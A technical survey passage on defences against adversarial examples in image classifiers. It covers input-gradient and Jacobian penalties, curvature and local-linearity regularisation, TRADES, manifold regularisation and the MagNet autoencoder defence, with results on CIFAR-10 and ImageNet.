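Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. For the cross-entropy loss,

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − e),

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A loss-gradient penalty can therefore fall in two ways: J can shrink, or p can approach e.

If the correct logit in a two-class classifier leads by m = 2, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and its input gradient has length ‖∇m‖/(1 + eᵐ), or about 0.119‖∇m‖. If training multiplies both logits by ten, the length becomes 10‖∇m‖/(1 + e²⁰), or about 2 × 10⁻⁸‖∇m‖. The loss gradient shrinks by a factor of almost six million, but the decision boundary does not move. The Jacobian grows tenfold, so a Jacobian penalty would oppose this change. A network can also reduce a Jacobian penalty without moving the boundary, by scaling its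 logits down, but this lowers its confidence and so raises the loss, which limits the scaling.

Finlay and Oberman give a bound that accounts for both effects. Let ℓ(x) be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, so that ℓ is negative when the classifier is right. Let ω(ε) be the largest error of the linear approximation to ℓ for steps up to size ε. No perturbation smaller than ε can change the answer if

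(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* ≥ ε.

The robustness bound subtracts a curvature term, ω, from the classifier's lead and divides the result by the gradient length. In a CIFAR-10 network that Finlay and Oberman trained with a strong l2 penalty, the mean gradient length was 0.35 and ω(0.5) was about 0.02. An image with a lead of 0.3 and this average gradient gives (0.3 − 0.02)/0.35 = 0.8, which exceeds 0.5, so the bound guarantees robustness within an l2 radius of 0.5. In the undefended network ω(0.5) was 1.80, so the bound guarantees nothing at that radius, because a lead cannot exceed 1.

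Computing a loss gradient takes one backward pass, but computing the full Jacobian J takes one per class, or a thousand on ImageNet. A single pass is enough to estimate the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F². If v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1, then ‖Jᵀv‖₂² is an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖_F², and computing Jᵀv takes one backward pass. Judy Hoffman, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida used a method of this kind in 2019 to penalise the Frobenius norm.

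### The early record

In 2017 Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed penalising the squared l2 norm of the loss gradient as a defence. They tested it on small image datasets against FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM that aims for a chosen wrong class, and an attack that changes a few influential pixels. In 2018 Daniel Jakubovitz and Raja Giryes penalised the Jacobian of the logits and added DeepFool to the attacks tested. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linearised classifier. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida attacked their networks with PGD and an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

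By 2019, according to Finlay and Oberman, the evidence for gradient penalties was mixed, and no gradient penalty had matched multi-step adversarial training. Researchers also distrusted any defence based on small gradients, because Athalye and colleagues had shown that such defences often only masked the gradients. Gradient penalties had not been used on large networks because they required double backpropagation.

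Finlay and Oberman tried to answer all three objections. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with four methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Besides PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, they used the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients, and LogBarrier, which does not rely on the slope at the starting image. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but another attack found a closer one for a significant share.

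On CIFAR-10, a network with a squared l1 penalty had a clean accuracy of 91.0% and a robust accuracy of 41.3% at 8/255. Seven-step adversarial training gave 83.7% and 54.0%, but took 12.1 hours instead of 5.2. Finlay and Oberman say adversarial training leads by about 5%, but in their results the best models of each kind differ by 1.7 points at 2/255 and by 12.7 points at 8/255. Against l2 attacks, their strongest penalty did slightly better than adversarial training, with a mean perturbation of 0.81 against 0.74. This comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarially trained network was trained against l-infinity attacks.

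Finlay and Oberman also used their bound as evidence against gradient masking, but they could only estimate ω from samples. At 8/255, attacks caused an error of 58.7% on the penalised network, above the estimated upper bound of 55.3%. As they acknowledge, the estimated bound is a useful diagnostic but does not certify robustness.

On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. With the strongest l2 penalty, the error at 2/255 fell from 90.2% to 52.8%, but at 8/255 it was still 95.9%. They lacked the resources to train an ImageNet network adversarially for comparison.

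### A transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used Swin-B, the base-size version of a vision transformer, and started from a network that others had already trained on ImageNet. For another 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, they minimised

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The network receives pixel values that the software has divided by their standard deviation, σ = 0.225, so a change of ε in a pixel changes the network's input by ε/σ, or about 0.070. The weights 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty 1.5 times as strong, relative to the loss, as the first-order derivation suggests for this budget. To first order, the objective is one-step adversarial training at 6/255.

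The comparison network had the same architecture and a similar starting point. It trained on adversarial examples made with three PGD steps, following the best recipe then available. The accuracies under AutoAttack were as follows.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.749 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.848 |
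| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.943 |

The penalised network achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one with 63% of the compute per batch, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. It needed less compute because the penalty with double backpropagation takes five passes through the network, while three PGD steps and a weight update take eight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the small gaps between the two networks at 1/255 and 2/255 might be larger if the adversarially trained network had been trained for those budgets.

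Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, with a weight of 0.6 on the ordinary loss, increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The same team found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and a budget of 8/255. The penalty gave 39.60% robust accuracy and 77.74% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%.

One-step adversarial training did much worse than the penalty that approximates it. On the Swin network, training on FGSM examples with a random start collapsed after about 43 epochs. At epoch 57 the network still classified 52% of FGSM examples correctly, but only 9.78% of those made with 100 steps of PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse this way and needed no random start.

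### Smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference from earlier results to the activation function. Most earlier networks used ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. GeLU (the usual choice in vision transformers) and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change smoothly.

A single unit shows why this matters for a penalty on the gradient. Let f(x) = a · φ(wx), with activation function φ. The input gradient is g = a·w·φ′(wx), and its derivative with respect to the weight w is

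a·φ′(wx) + a·w·x·φ″(wx).

The second term describes how a change in w alters the unit's slope. For ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so this term contributes nothing to the gradient used in training. But a finite change in w can still switch the unit on or off and make g jump. The derivative used for gradient descent on the penalty does not account for these jumps.

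To test the effect, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs. This cut its accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned it for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with both defences and ran AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
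| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU improved the penalised network by 23 points and the adversarially trained one by one point. At this penalty strength, the ReLU network could not fit even clean images. ReLU networks can still benefit from a gradient penalty, as Finlay and Oberman's did. Their finite difference may have helped, because it measures the change in loss over a short distance, including any kinks along the way. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate. Without them, even smooth networks failed to train at the necessary penalty strength, which may be another reason for the poor early results.

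For adversarial training, the best activation function is considerably sharper than GeLU or SiLU. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the sharpness of three families of smooth functions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, compared with 0.5 for SiLU. The peak appeared with three methods of adversarial training, although each setting had only one training run. Yu and colleagues did not test gradient penalties, which depend on φ″ more directly.

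### Checks for gradient masking

A network can shrink its loss gradient just by becoming more confident, so a failed PGD attack is not enough to support the 2024 result. AutoAttack provides some further support, because confidence alone does not defeat all of its attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran an extended version with more losses and an additional boundary attack, which increased the attack's success rate by only 0.08 points. Doubling the steps in the gradient-based attacks increased it by 0.02 points.

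They then made adversarial examples with 100 PGD steps against the adversarially trained network and tested the penalised network on them. It classified 63.59% correctly. Its accuracy was lower, at 54%, when the same attack used its own gradients, and 51.58% under AutoAttack. If the penalty had merely made the gradients useless, the examples from the other network should have reduced accuracy more. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew, and the attack's results levelled off as the number of steps increased. The penalised network therefore passes the main checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed, which is good reason to regard its robustness at 4/255 as real.

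### What the gradient norms predict

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the mean l1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images for several public networks. Multiplying this norm by ε gives the mean first-order increase in the loss. The paper does not state the input scale used for the norms. The table below assumes pixel values between 0 and 1, so ε = 4/255 ≈ 0.0157. If the gradients were taken with respect to inputs already divided by σ, every estimated increase is 4.4 times as large.

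| Network | Training | Mean ‖g‖₁ | Estimated increase in loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 3,013 | 47.3 | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.82 | 0.89 | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 3,892 | 61.1 | 0% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37.42 | 0.59 | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 2,408 | 37.8 | 0% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 33.73 | 0.53 | 59.56% |

Guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For the ordinary Swin-B, the linear estimate of the loss increase reaches 6.9 at a budget of 6.9/3,892 ≈ 0.0018, less than half of one brightness step. The estimate of 61 at the full budget is not a realistic loss, but it is consistent with AutoAttack's complete success even at 1/255. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with smaller estimates have higher robust accuracy.

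An exception to these averages was the 0.25% of images on which ten steps of PGD failed against the ordinary ResNet-50. Their mean gradient norm was 0.030, hundreds of times smaller than on the images where PGD failed against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. By the first-order estimate, they should have been the safest images, but AutoAttack succeeded on every one. Their gradients were probably tiny because the network was extremely confident, as in the example with the rescaled logits.

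### Larger budgets and the direction of the gradient

The penalty controls the slope at the training images, so its effect should weaken as the attacker moves away from them. At budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, the penalised Swin-B trailed adversarial training by 0.42, 1.18 and 4.54 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues extended the comparison to 32/255 with 100 PGD steps and found that the gap kept growing but stayed below ten points. They did not run AutoAttack at these larger budgets, so the true accuracies may be lower.

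They also followed the loss from 1,000 clean images towards adversarial versions of them. The penalised and adversarially trained networks started with similar gradient norms. The penalised network had the lower loss very close to the clean image, but its gradient then grew faster because of greater curvature, and its loss was higher farther out. Adversarial training uses points near the edge of the perturbation budget, whereas the penalty was computed only on clean images.

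Applying the penalty at adversarially perturbed images closed the gap, reaching 56.49% robust accuracy compared with 56.12% for adversarial training alone. But this version started from the adversarially trained network and ran for just one more epoch, so most of its robustness came from the earlier adversarial training.

The same team tried to change the direction of the gradient without penalising its length. The pixels with large gradients tend to lie on the edges of objects in robust networks and in flat areas in ordinary networks. Training Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image gave 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. A variant that aligned only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges gave no robustness. The network met this objective with gradients that looked like the image but flipped sign from pixel to pixel.

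### Recent work and current standings

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, proposed a different Jacobian penalty, based on the two-to-infinity norm. This norm is the l2 length of a matrix's longest row. They write the Jacobian with one row per input value, so the norm measures how strongly the logits respond to the most influential single value. To first order, a perturbation δ moves the logits by at most this norm times ‖δ‖₁, so the penalty matches an attacker with an l1 budget.

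Calculating every row would take too much compute, so Tsyganov and colleagues estimate all the squared row lengths at once by multiplying the Jacobian and its transpose by random vectors of +1s and −1s. They then compute the exact length of the row with the largest estimate. Applying the penalty at only one in 50 training steps still improved clean accuracy and added almost no training time.

On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 11.7% to 14.5%, while a Frobenius penalty raised it to 13.3%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 23.4%. These tests are weak because the l-infinity budget was 2/255, PGD took only two steps, and there was no AutoAttack evaluation. The penalty may have made the network harder to attack in two steps without making it more robust to a longer attack.

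*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method for training without computing input gradients. For a network with 784 inputs, the method finds seven directions to which the network is especially sensitive. Removing these directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect. Training takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch. Adversarial examples transferred from other networks were less effective than those made against the defended network itself, which is evidence against gradient masking. But at large budgets the method performs substantially worse than multi-step adversarial training, much as the gradient penalty does.

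The strongest published ImageNet results are now well above both networks in the 2024 comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 robust ImageNet models under AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, with robust accuracies from 26% to 64%. One of these models, a Swin-L variant called MeanSparse, has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 60.1% for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. Both outperform the penalised Swin-B (51.58%) partly because they are larger, since moving from Swin-B to Swin-L alone raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training by 3.4 points.

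## Penalties on curvature, local linearity and change of prediction

The penalised Swin-B did worse relative to adversarial training at larger budgets, partly because its loss curved upwards away from the training points. Other defences act on the loss or prediction at some distance from the data point.

### What the slope leaves out

To second order, the loss near a data point is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

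where g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Each eigenvalue of H gives the curvature along one direction. A first-order penalty shrinks g but puts no direct limit on H.

Suppose a two-class classifier has a single input value, the budget is 8/255 ≈ 0.031, and the loss near some data point is 0.1 + 1,000δ², where δ is the change in the input. The slope at the data point is zero, so a gradient penalty there is also zero. But the loss rises to 1.08 at the edge of the budget. The classifier gives the wrong answer once the loss exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which happens at δ ≈ 0.024, or about six brightness steps.

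This loss also defeats FGSM, the simplest attack, which follows the sign of the slope. The slope is zero at the original input, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. PGD with a random start still succeeds, because the loss slopes upwards everywhere else. Suppose instead that the loss stays at 0.1 until δ = 0.02 and then rises with a slope of 100, reaching 1.24 at the edge of the budget. The gradient is then zero on 82% of the interval, and PGD succeeds only if it starts in the remaining 18%. With 3,072 input values, the share of useful starting points could be far smaller.

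Real networks have this problem in a milder form. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 4/255. It classified 38.0% of the images correctly under FGSM, a one-step attack, but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After some extra training on adversarial examples, the figures were much closer, at 61.0% and 56.9%, and the curvature of the loss had dropped sharply.

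They also derived a bound that shows how slope and curvature interact. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H. If the quadratic approximation holds, the smallest successful perturbation r has an l2 length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

When the curvature is large, reducing the slope further barely raises the bound. In the quadratic example, c is 0.593 and the curvature ν is 2,000. With a slope of 1 the bound is 0.0239, and reducing the slope to zero only raises it to 0.0244. Reducing the curvature to 200 while keeping the slope at 1 raises it to 0.072.

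### Curvature regularisation (CURE)

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether low curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks or only accompanies it. So they trained networks directly for low curvature, without adversarial examples, and called the method CURE.

The natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals ‖H‖_F². A loss can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so without squaring, large positive and negative curvatures could cancel. Zhai and Zhang (2015) had pointed out in *Manifold Regularized Discriminative Neural Networks* that training on noisy inputs penalises the trace of H, which is the plain sum of the eigenvalues.

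Computing H in full would take too long, so CURE approximates its effect on a single direction z:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h.

Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions would give ‖H‖_F², but only a few eigenvalues are large and most random directions would largely miss them. Earlier work had found high curvature along the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature. It averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. They set z to the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and minimised

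L(x) + γ ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖².

The step length h must not be too small. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its logits are zero almost everywhere, and an exact Hessian would not capture the kinks between the pieces. CURE used h = 1.5. The paper says pixel values run from 0 to 255, which would make the change per pixel about 0.03 of a brightness level. If the values ran from 0 to 1, each pixel would change by about seven levels, close to the attack budget of eight. The second reading fits better with the stated aim of measuring curvature across the attacker's neighbourhood.

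The team fine-tuned existing CIFAR-10 networks for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training, and a larger Wide-ResNet reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. The penalty takes two backward passes, whereas adversarial training against a strong attack takes around ten. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the Wide-ResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%, so there was little sign of gradient masking.

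The CURE networks had almost the same curvature profile as adversarially fine-tuned ones. This supports the idea that low curvature causes much of the robustness, but the remaining gap of four to seven points suggests that it is not the only cause. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings explained the gap.

Their conclusion is compatible with that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, though the two seem to conflict. A network with a linear loss is easy to attack if the slope is steep and robust if it is gentle. Linearity ensures that the slope at the data point is a reliable guide to the rest of the ball.

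### Local linearity regularisation (LLR)

CURE compares the gradient at two points, so it can miss a rise that begins elsewhere in the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead searched the ball for the point where the linear approximation fails most:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · g|.

This γ, which is unrelated to the weight γ in CURE, measures local non-linearity. It is 0.98 in the quadratic example above and 1.14 for the loss that is flat and then steep, although the slope at the data point is zero in both cases.

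Adding and subtracting the linear term gives, for every δ in the ball,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ · g| + γ(ε, x).

So if γ and the linear term are both small, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by much. LLR therefore penalises both. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball around x.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the departure from the linear approximation, ending at a perturbation δ*.
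3. Update the weights to reduce L(x) + λγ + μ|δ* · g|, with γ evaluated at δ*.

Qin and colleagues also showed why the γ term can work alone. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so a perturbation that moves the logits enough to change the loss steeply also makes the loss depart from linearity. Ignoring an approximation error, |δ · g| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the linear change in the loss is at most about 0.47. In practice, penalising |δ · g| as well still helped, especially on ImageNet.

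The method came from an observation about adversarial training. When Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples made with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. With four steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to 45.91%. Using 16 steps added only 0.2 points more. The networks trained with one or two steps had a jagged loss surface on which short attacks failed.

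Adding γ to the training loss penalises jaggedness directly. With two search steps and no linear term, LLR gave 44.50% robust accuracy under the strongest attack, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0%.

### Penalising a change of prediction

The penalties so far depend on the correct label through the loss. A consistency penalty needs no label, because it compares the network's prediction at x with its prediction nearby. In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) reason that a classifier is robust at x exactly when its prediction at x is correct and stays the same throughout the ball around x. Training can therefore use a separate term for each condition.

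Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training in 2015, chiefly to improve accuracy on clean data, including cases where most training examples have no label. Write p(x) for the network's predicted probabilities. The penalty is

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and a search that starts at x cannot move. As in the quadratic example, the direction of the worst small step depends on the second derivatives.

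Virtual adversarial training finds this direction by power iteration. It starts with a random direction d, moves x by a tiny multiple of d, and computes the gradient of the divergence at that point. This gradient is approximately proportional to Gd, where G is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. Multiplying by G stretches the component along the direction of greatest curvature more than any other, so the result, scaled back to length 1, is a better guess than d. One round is usually enough. The penalty is the divergence after a step of length ε in the new direction.

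TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, uses a similar penalty as a defence. It minimises

L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

The search first adds a little noise to x, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at x itself, and then uses PGD to increase the divergence. The weight β sets how much clean accuracy to trade for stability.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.4 at the worst point nearby. Adversarial training assigns a loss of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. TRADES assigns a clean loss of 0.11 plus β times a divergence of 0.55. The methods differ more when the network is wrong at x. Adversarial training then pushes the prediction for the perturbed image towards the correct label, while TRADES pushes only the clean prediction towards it and keeps nearby predictions close to the clean one.

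### How the methods compared

Qin and colleagues trained the same Wide-ResNet architecture, with a smooth activation function, using each of these defences except virtual adversarial training. They then attacked the trained networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their untargeted attack pushes the input towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. Their multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class separately and succeeds if any attempt works.

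| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training led under the untargeted attack but fell behind both LLR and TRADES under the stronger multi-targeted attack. LLR's lead over TRADES is less secure than it looks in the table. The network released by Zhang and colleagues, which has a different architecture, kept 52.58% accuracy under the same multi-targeted attack, only 0.2 points less than LLR. Qin and colleagues note that TRADES had scored 55% under a much weaker attack.

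On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR gave a ResNet-152 a clean accuracy of 72.7% and a robust accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. On 128 TPU cores, LLR trained in 7 hours with two search steps, while adversarial training took 36 hours with 30. These robust accuracies come from the untargeted attack on 1,000 images, because targeting every wrong class would have taken days. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack had overestimated LLR's robust accuracy by two points.

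At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLR lost its advantage over adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues doubted that this budget made sense, because the perturbed images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes, and the assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball had started to fail.

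These experiments predate AutoAttack and belong to the history of the subject.

### A difference of degree from adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss in the ball, which we can also write as

max L(x + δ) = L(x) + max [L(x + δ) − L(x)].

The right-hand side is the clean loss plus a penalty on the largest rise in the loss. In this form, adversarial training is itself a smoothness penalty, and its inner search closely resembles those of LLR and TRADES.

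| Training | What the penalty measures | Where training measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Slope of the loss | At the clean input |
| CURE | Change in the slope | One fixed step along the gradient's sign |
| Virtual adversarial training | Change of prediction | One step in a direction found by power iteration |
| LLR | Departure from a linear loss | Worst point found in a few steps |
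| TRADES | Change of prediction | Worst point found by PGD |
| Adversarial training | Rise in the loss | Worst point found by PGD |

A longer search covers more of the ball and takes more computation. It also makes the method depend more on the chosen budget ε, since training searches for bad points only within that distance. All of these searches stay inside the ball around a training example.

### Random neighbours and graphs

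Some methods replace the search with random sampling. Zhai and Zhang penalised the expected squared change in the network's output under Gaussian noise, which to first order is the Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian. On MNIST, this penalty lowered the clean test error from 1.64% to 0.96%. A related penalty on the change in the loss worked better with a noise level of 0.5 than with the exact gradient, perhaps because larger noise samples the function farther from the data.

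Graph-based manifold regularisation, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues developed for learning from partly labelled data, compares training examples with each other. It treats them as the nodes of a graph and penalises

(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s),

where s sets the distance over which examples count as neighbours. If the examples cover the data manifold densely, this penalty makes f change slowly along it.

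Image datasets are much too sparse for that. Halving each of just 16 dimensions gives 65,536 cells, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Jin and Rinard therefore created artificial neighbours. For each image they drew a perturbation ρ that moves every input value up or down by ε at random, and they penalised ‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖². They dropped pairs made from different images, which lie so far apart that their weights are negligible. This reduces the graph to a separate smoothness penalty around each image. Nearly all of a random step points off the manifold, so despite its name the method mostly smooths the network in directions that leave the manifold.

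The penalty on the symmetric pair can be zero even when the function rises steeply on either side of x, because a function such as δ² takes the same value at both ends. Jin and Rinard's other penalty helps because it compares which ReLUs are active at x + ρ and at x − ρ, so it penalises kinks between the two points even when the outputs agree.

Combining the two penalties gave a small residual network 40.54% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 36.90% under an extended version of Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was only 69.95%. Under PGD, the output penalty alone gave 20.11% and the ReLU penalty alone gave 24.87%. Training took 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with a published figure of 80 hours for PGD training. For a smaller network, an exact verification method proved that 21.04% of test images had no adversarial example within the budget. Unlike attack results, this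 figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Stable predictions without a search

The Jacobian penalty that Tsyganov and colleagues proposed in 2025 needs no inner search, but it acts only on first derivatives at the training points. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* uses no input derivatives and instead bases its penalty on how ReLUs alter the signal inside the network.

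If z is the input to a layer of ReLUs, the layer returns σ(z), which replaces the negative entries of z with zero. The difference σ(z) − z is therefore the layer's correction to a purely linear network. Training passes this correction through all later layers with their ReLUs removed, which gives a vector φ of changes to the logits. There is one such vector per ReLU layer, and the penalty is

Σ L(f(x) + γφ, ŷ),

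where ŷ is the class that the network currently predicts and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. As in TRADES, the penalty rewards the network for keeping its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. It shifts the logits directly, however, and never evaluates the network at a perturbed input. A small φ is thus only indirect evidence that small input changes have small effects.

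The experiments used MNIST and AutoAttack, with an l2 budget given as a fraction of the image's own length.

| Relative budget | No defence | New penalty | Adversarial training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 76.03% |

The paper emphasises that the penalty matches adversarial training at budgets up to about 0.012, but the undefended network does almost as well at those budgets, so the match is weak evidence of robustness. The larger budgets are more informative. At 0.075 the penalty gives about four fifths of the improvement from adversarial training, and at 0.150 nearly three quarters. The gap is wider under l-infinity attacks, which neither network was trained against. At a budget of 0.1, the penalised network kept 70.05% accuracy and the adversarially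 trained one 88.67%.

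## MagNet and other defences that project inputs back to the data

The training penalties change the classifier, but in 2017 several teams returned to the idea of leaving it unchanged and cleaning its inputs. Gu and Rigazio's version had failed in 2014 once the attack targeted the cleaner and classifier together. The new defences assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, so moving an input back to the manifold should undo the attack. Their designers modelled the manifold with autoencoders and the generative models of the time, while later purifiers use diffusion models.

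### MagNet's detector and reformer

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) gave two reasons why a classifier gets an adversarial example wrong. The input may lie far from the manifold of normal images, where no class fits but the classifier must still output one. Or it may lie close to the manifold, in a region where the classifier generalises poorly. MagNet has one component for each case, and both use autoencoders trained only on normal images.

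The detector computes the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output, and rejects the input if the error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen chose thresholds at which each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images. If the input passes, the reformer sends ae(x) to the classifier in place of x.

For CIFAR-10, MagNet adds detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for an input x with those for the autoencoder's output, ae(x). The autoencoder barely changes a normal image, so the two predictions should agree. When the classifier is very confident, a disagreement can be hard to detect because both versions get a probability close to 1. The detectors therefore divide the logits by 10 or 40 before computing the probabilities.

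If the manifold were flat and the autoencoder perfect, ae would project inputs onto the manifold, and the reconstruction error would be the length of the perturbation's component perpendicular to the manifold. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a = 10, this reformer would remove any change to x₂, and the attacker's shortest successful step would grow from about 0.1 to 1. The reformer would leave a step along the manifold unchanged. Meng and Chen's definition of an adversarial example excludes such steps, because it covers only inputs that do not occur naturally.

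A decision on an adversarial example counted as correct if MagNet either rejected the input or classified it correctly. By this measure, MagNet was correct on 99.5% of the adversarial examples from the l2 Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, while the undefended classifiers got none right. MagNet reduced clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

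The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, that controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. On CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired most low-confidence examples, which had small perturbations, and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones. Both were less reliable in between, but their combined success rate stayed above 80% at every setting.

### The secret autoencoder

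The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier and computed the perturbations against it alone. When Meng and Chen attacked the classifier and a known reformer together on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about zero. They thought it very difficult for any defence to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, so they proposed a "graybox" threat model instead. In this model the attacker knows the defence's architecture, training data and training procedure but not its weights, which serve the same purpose as a secret key in cryptography.

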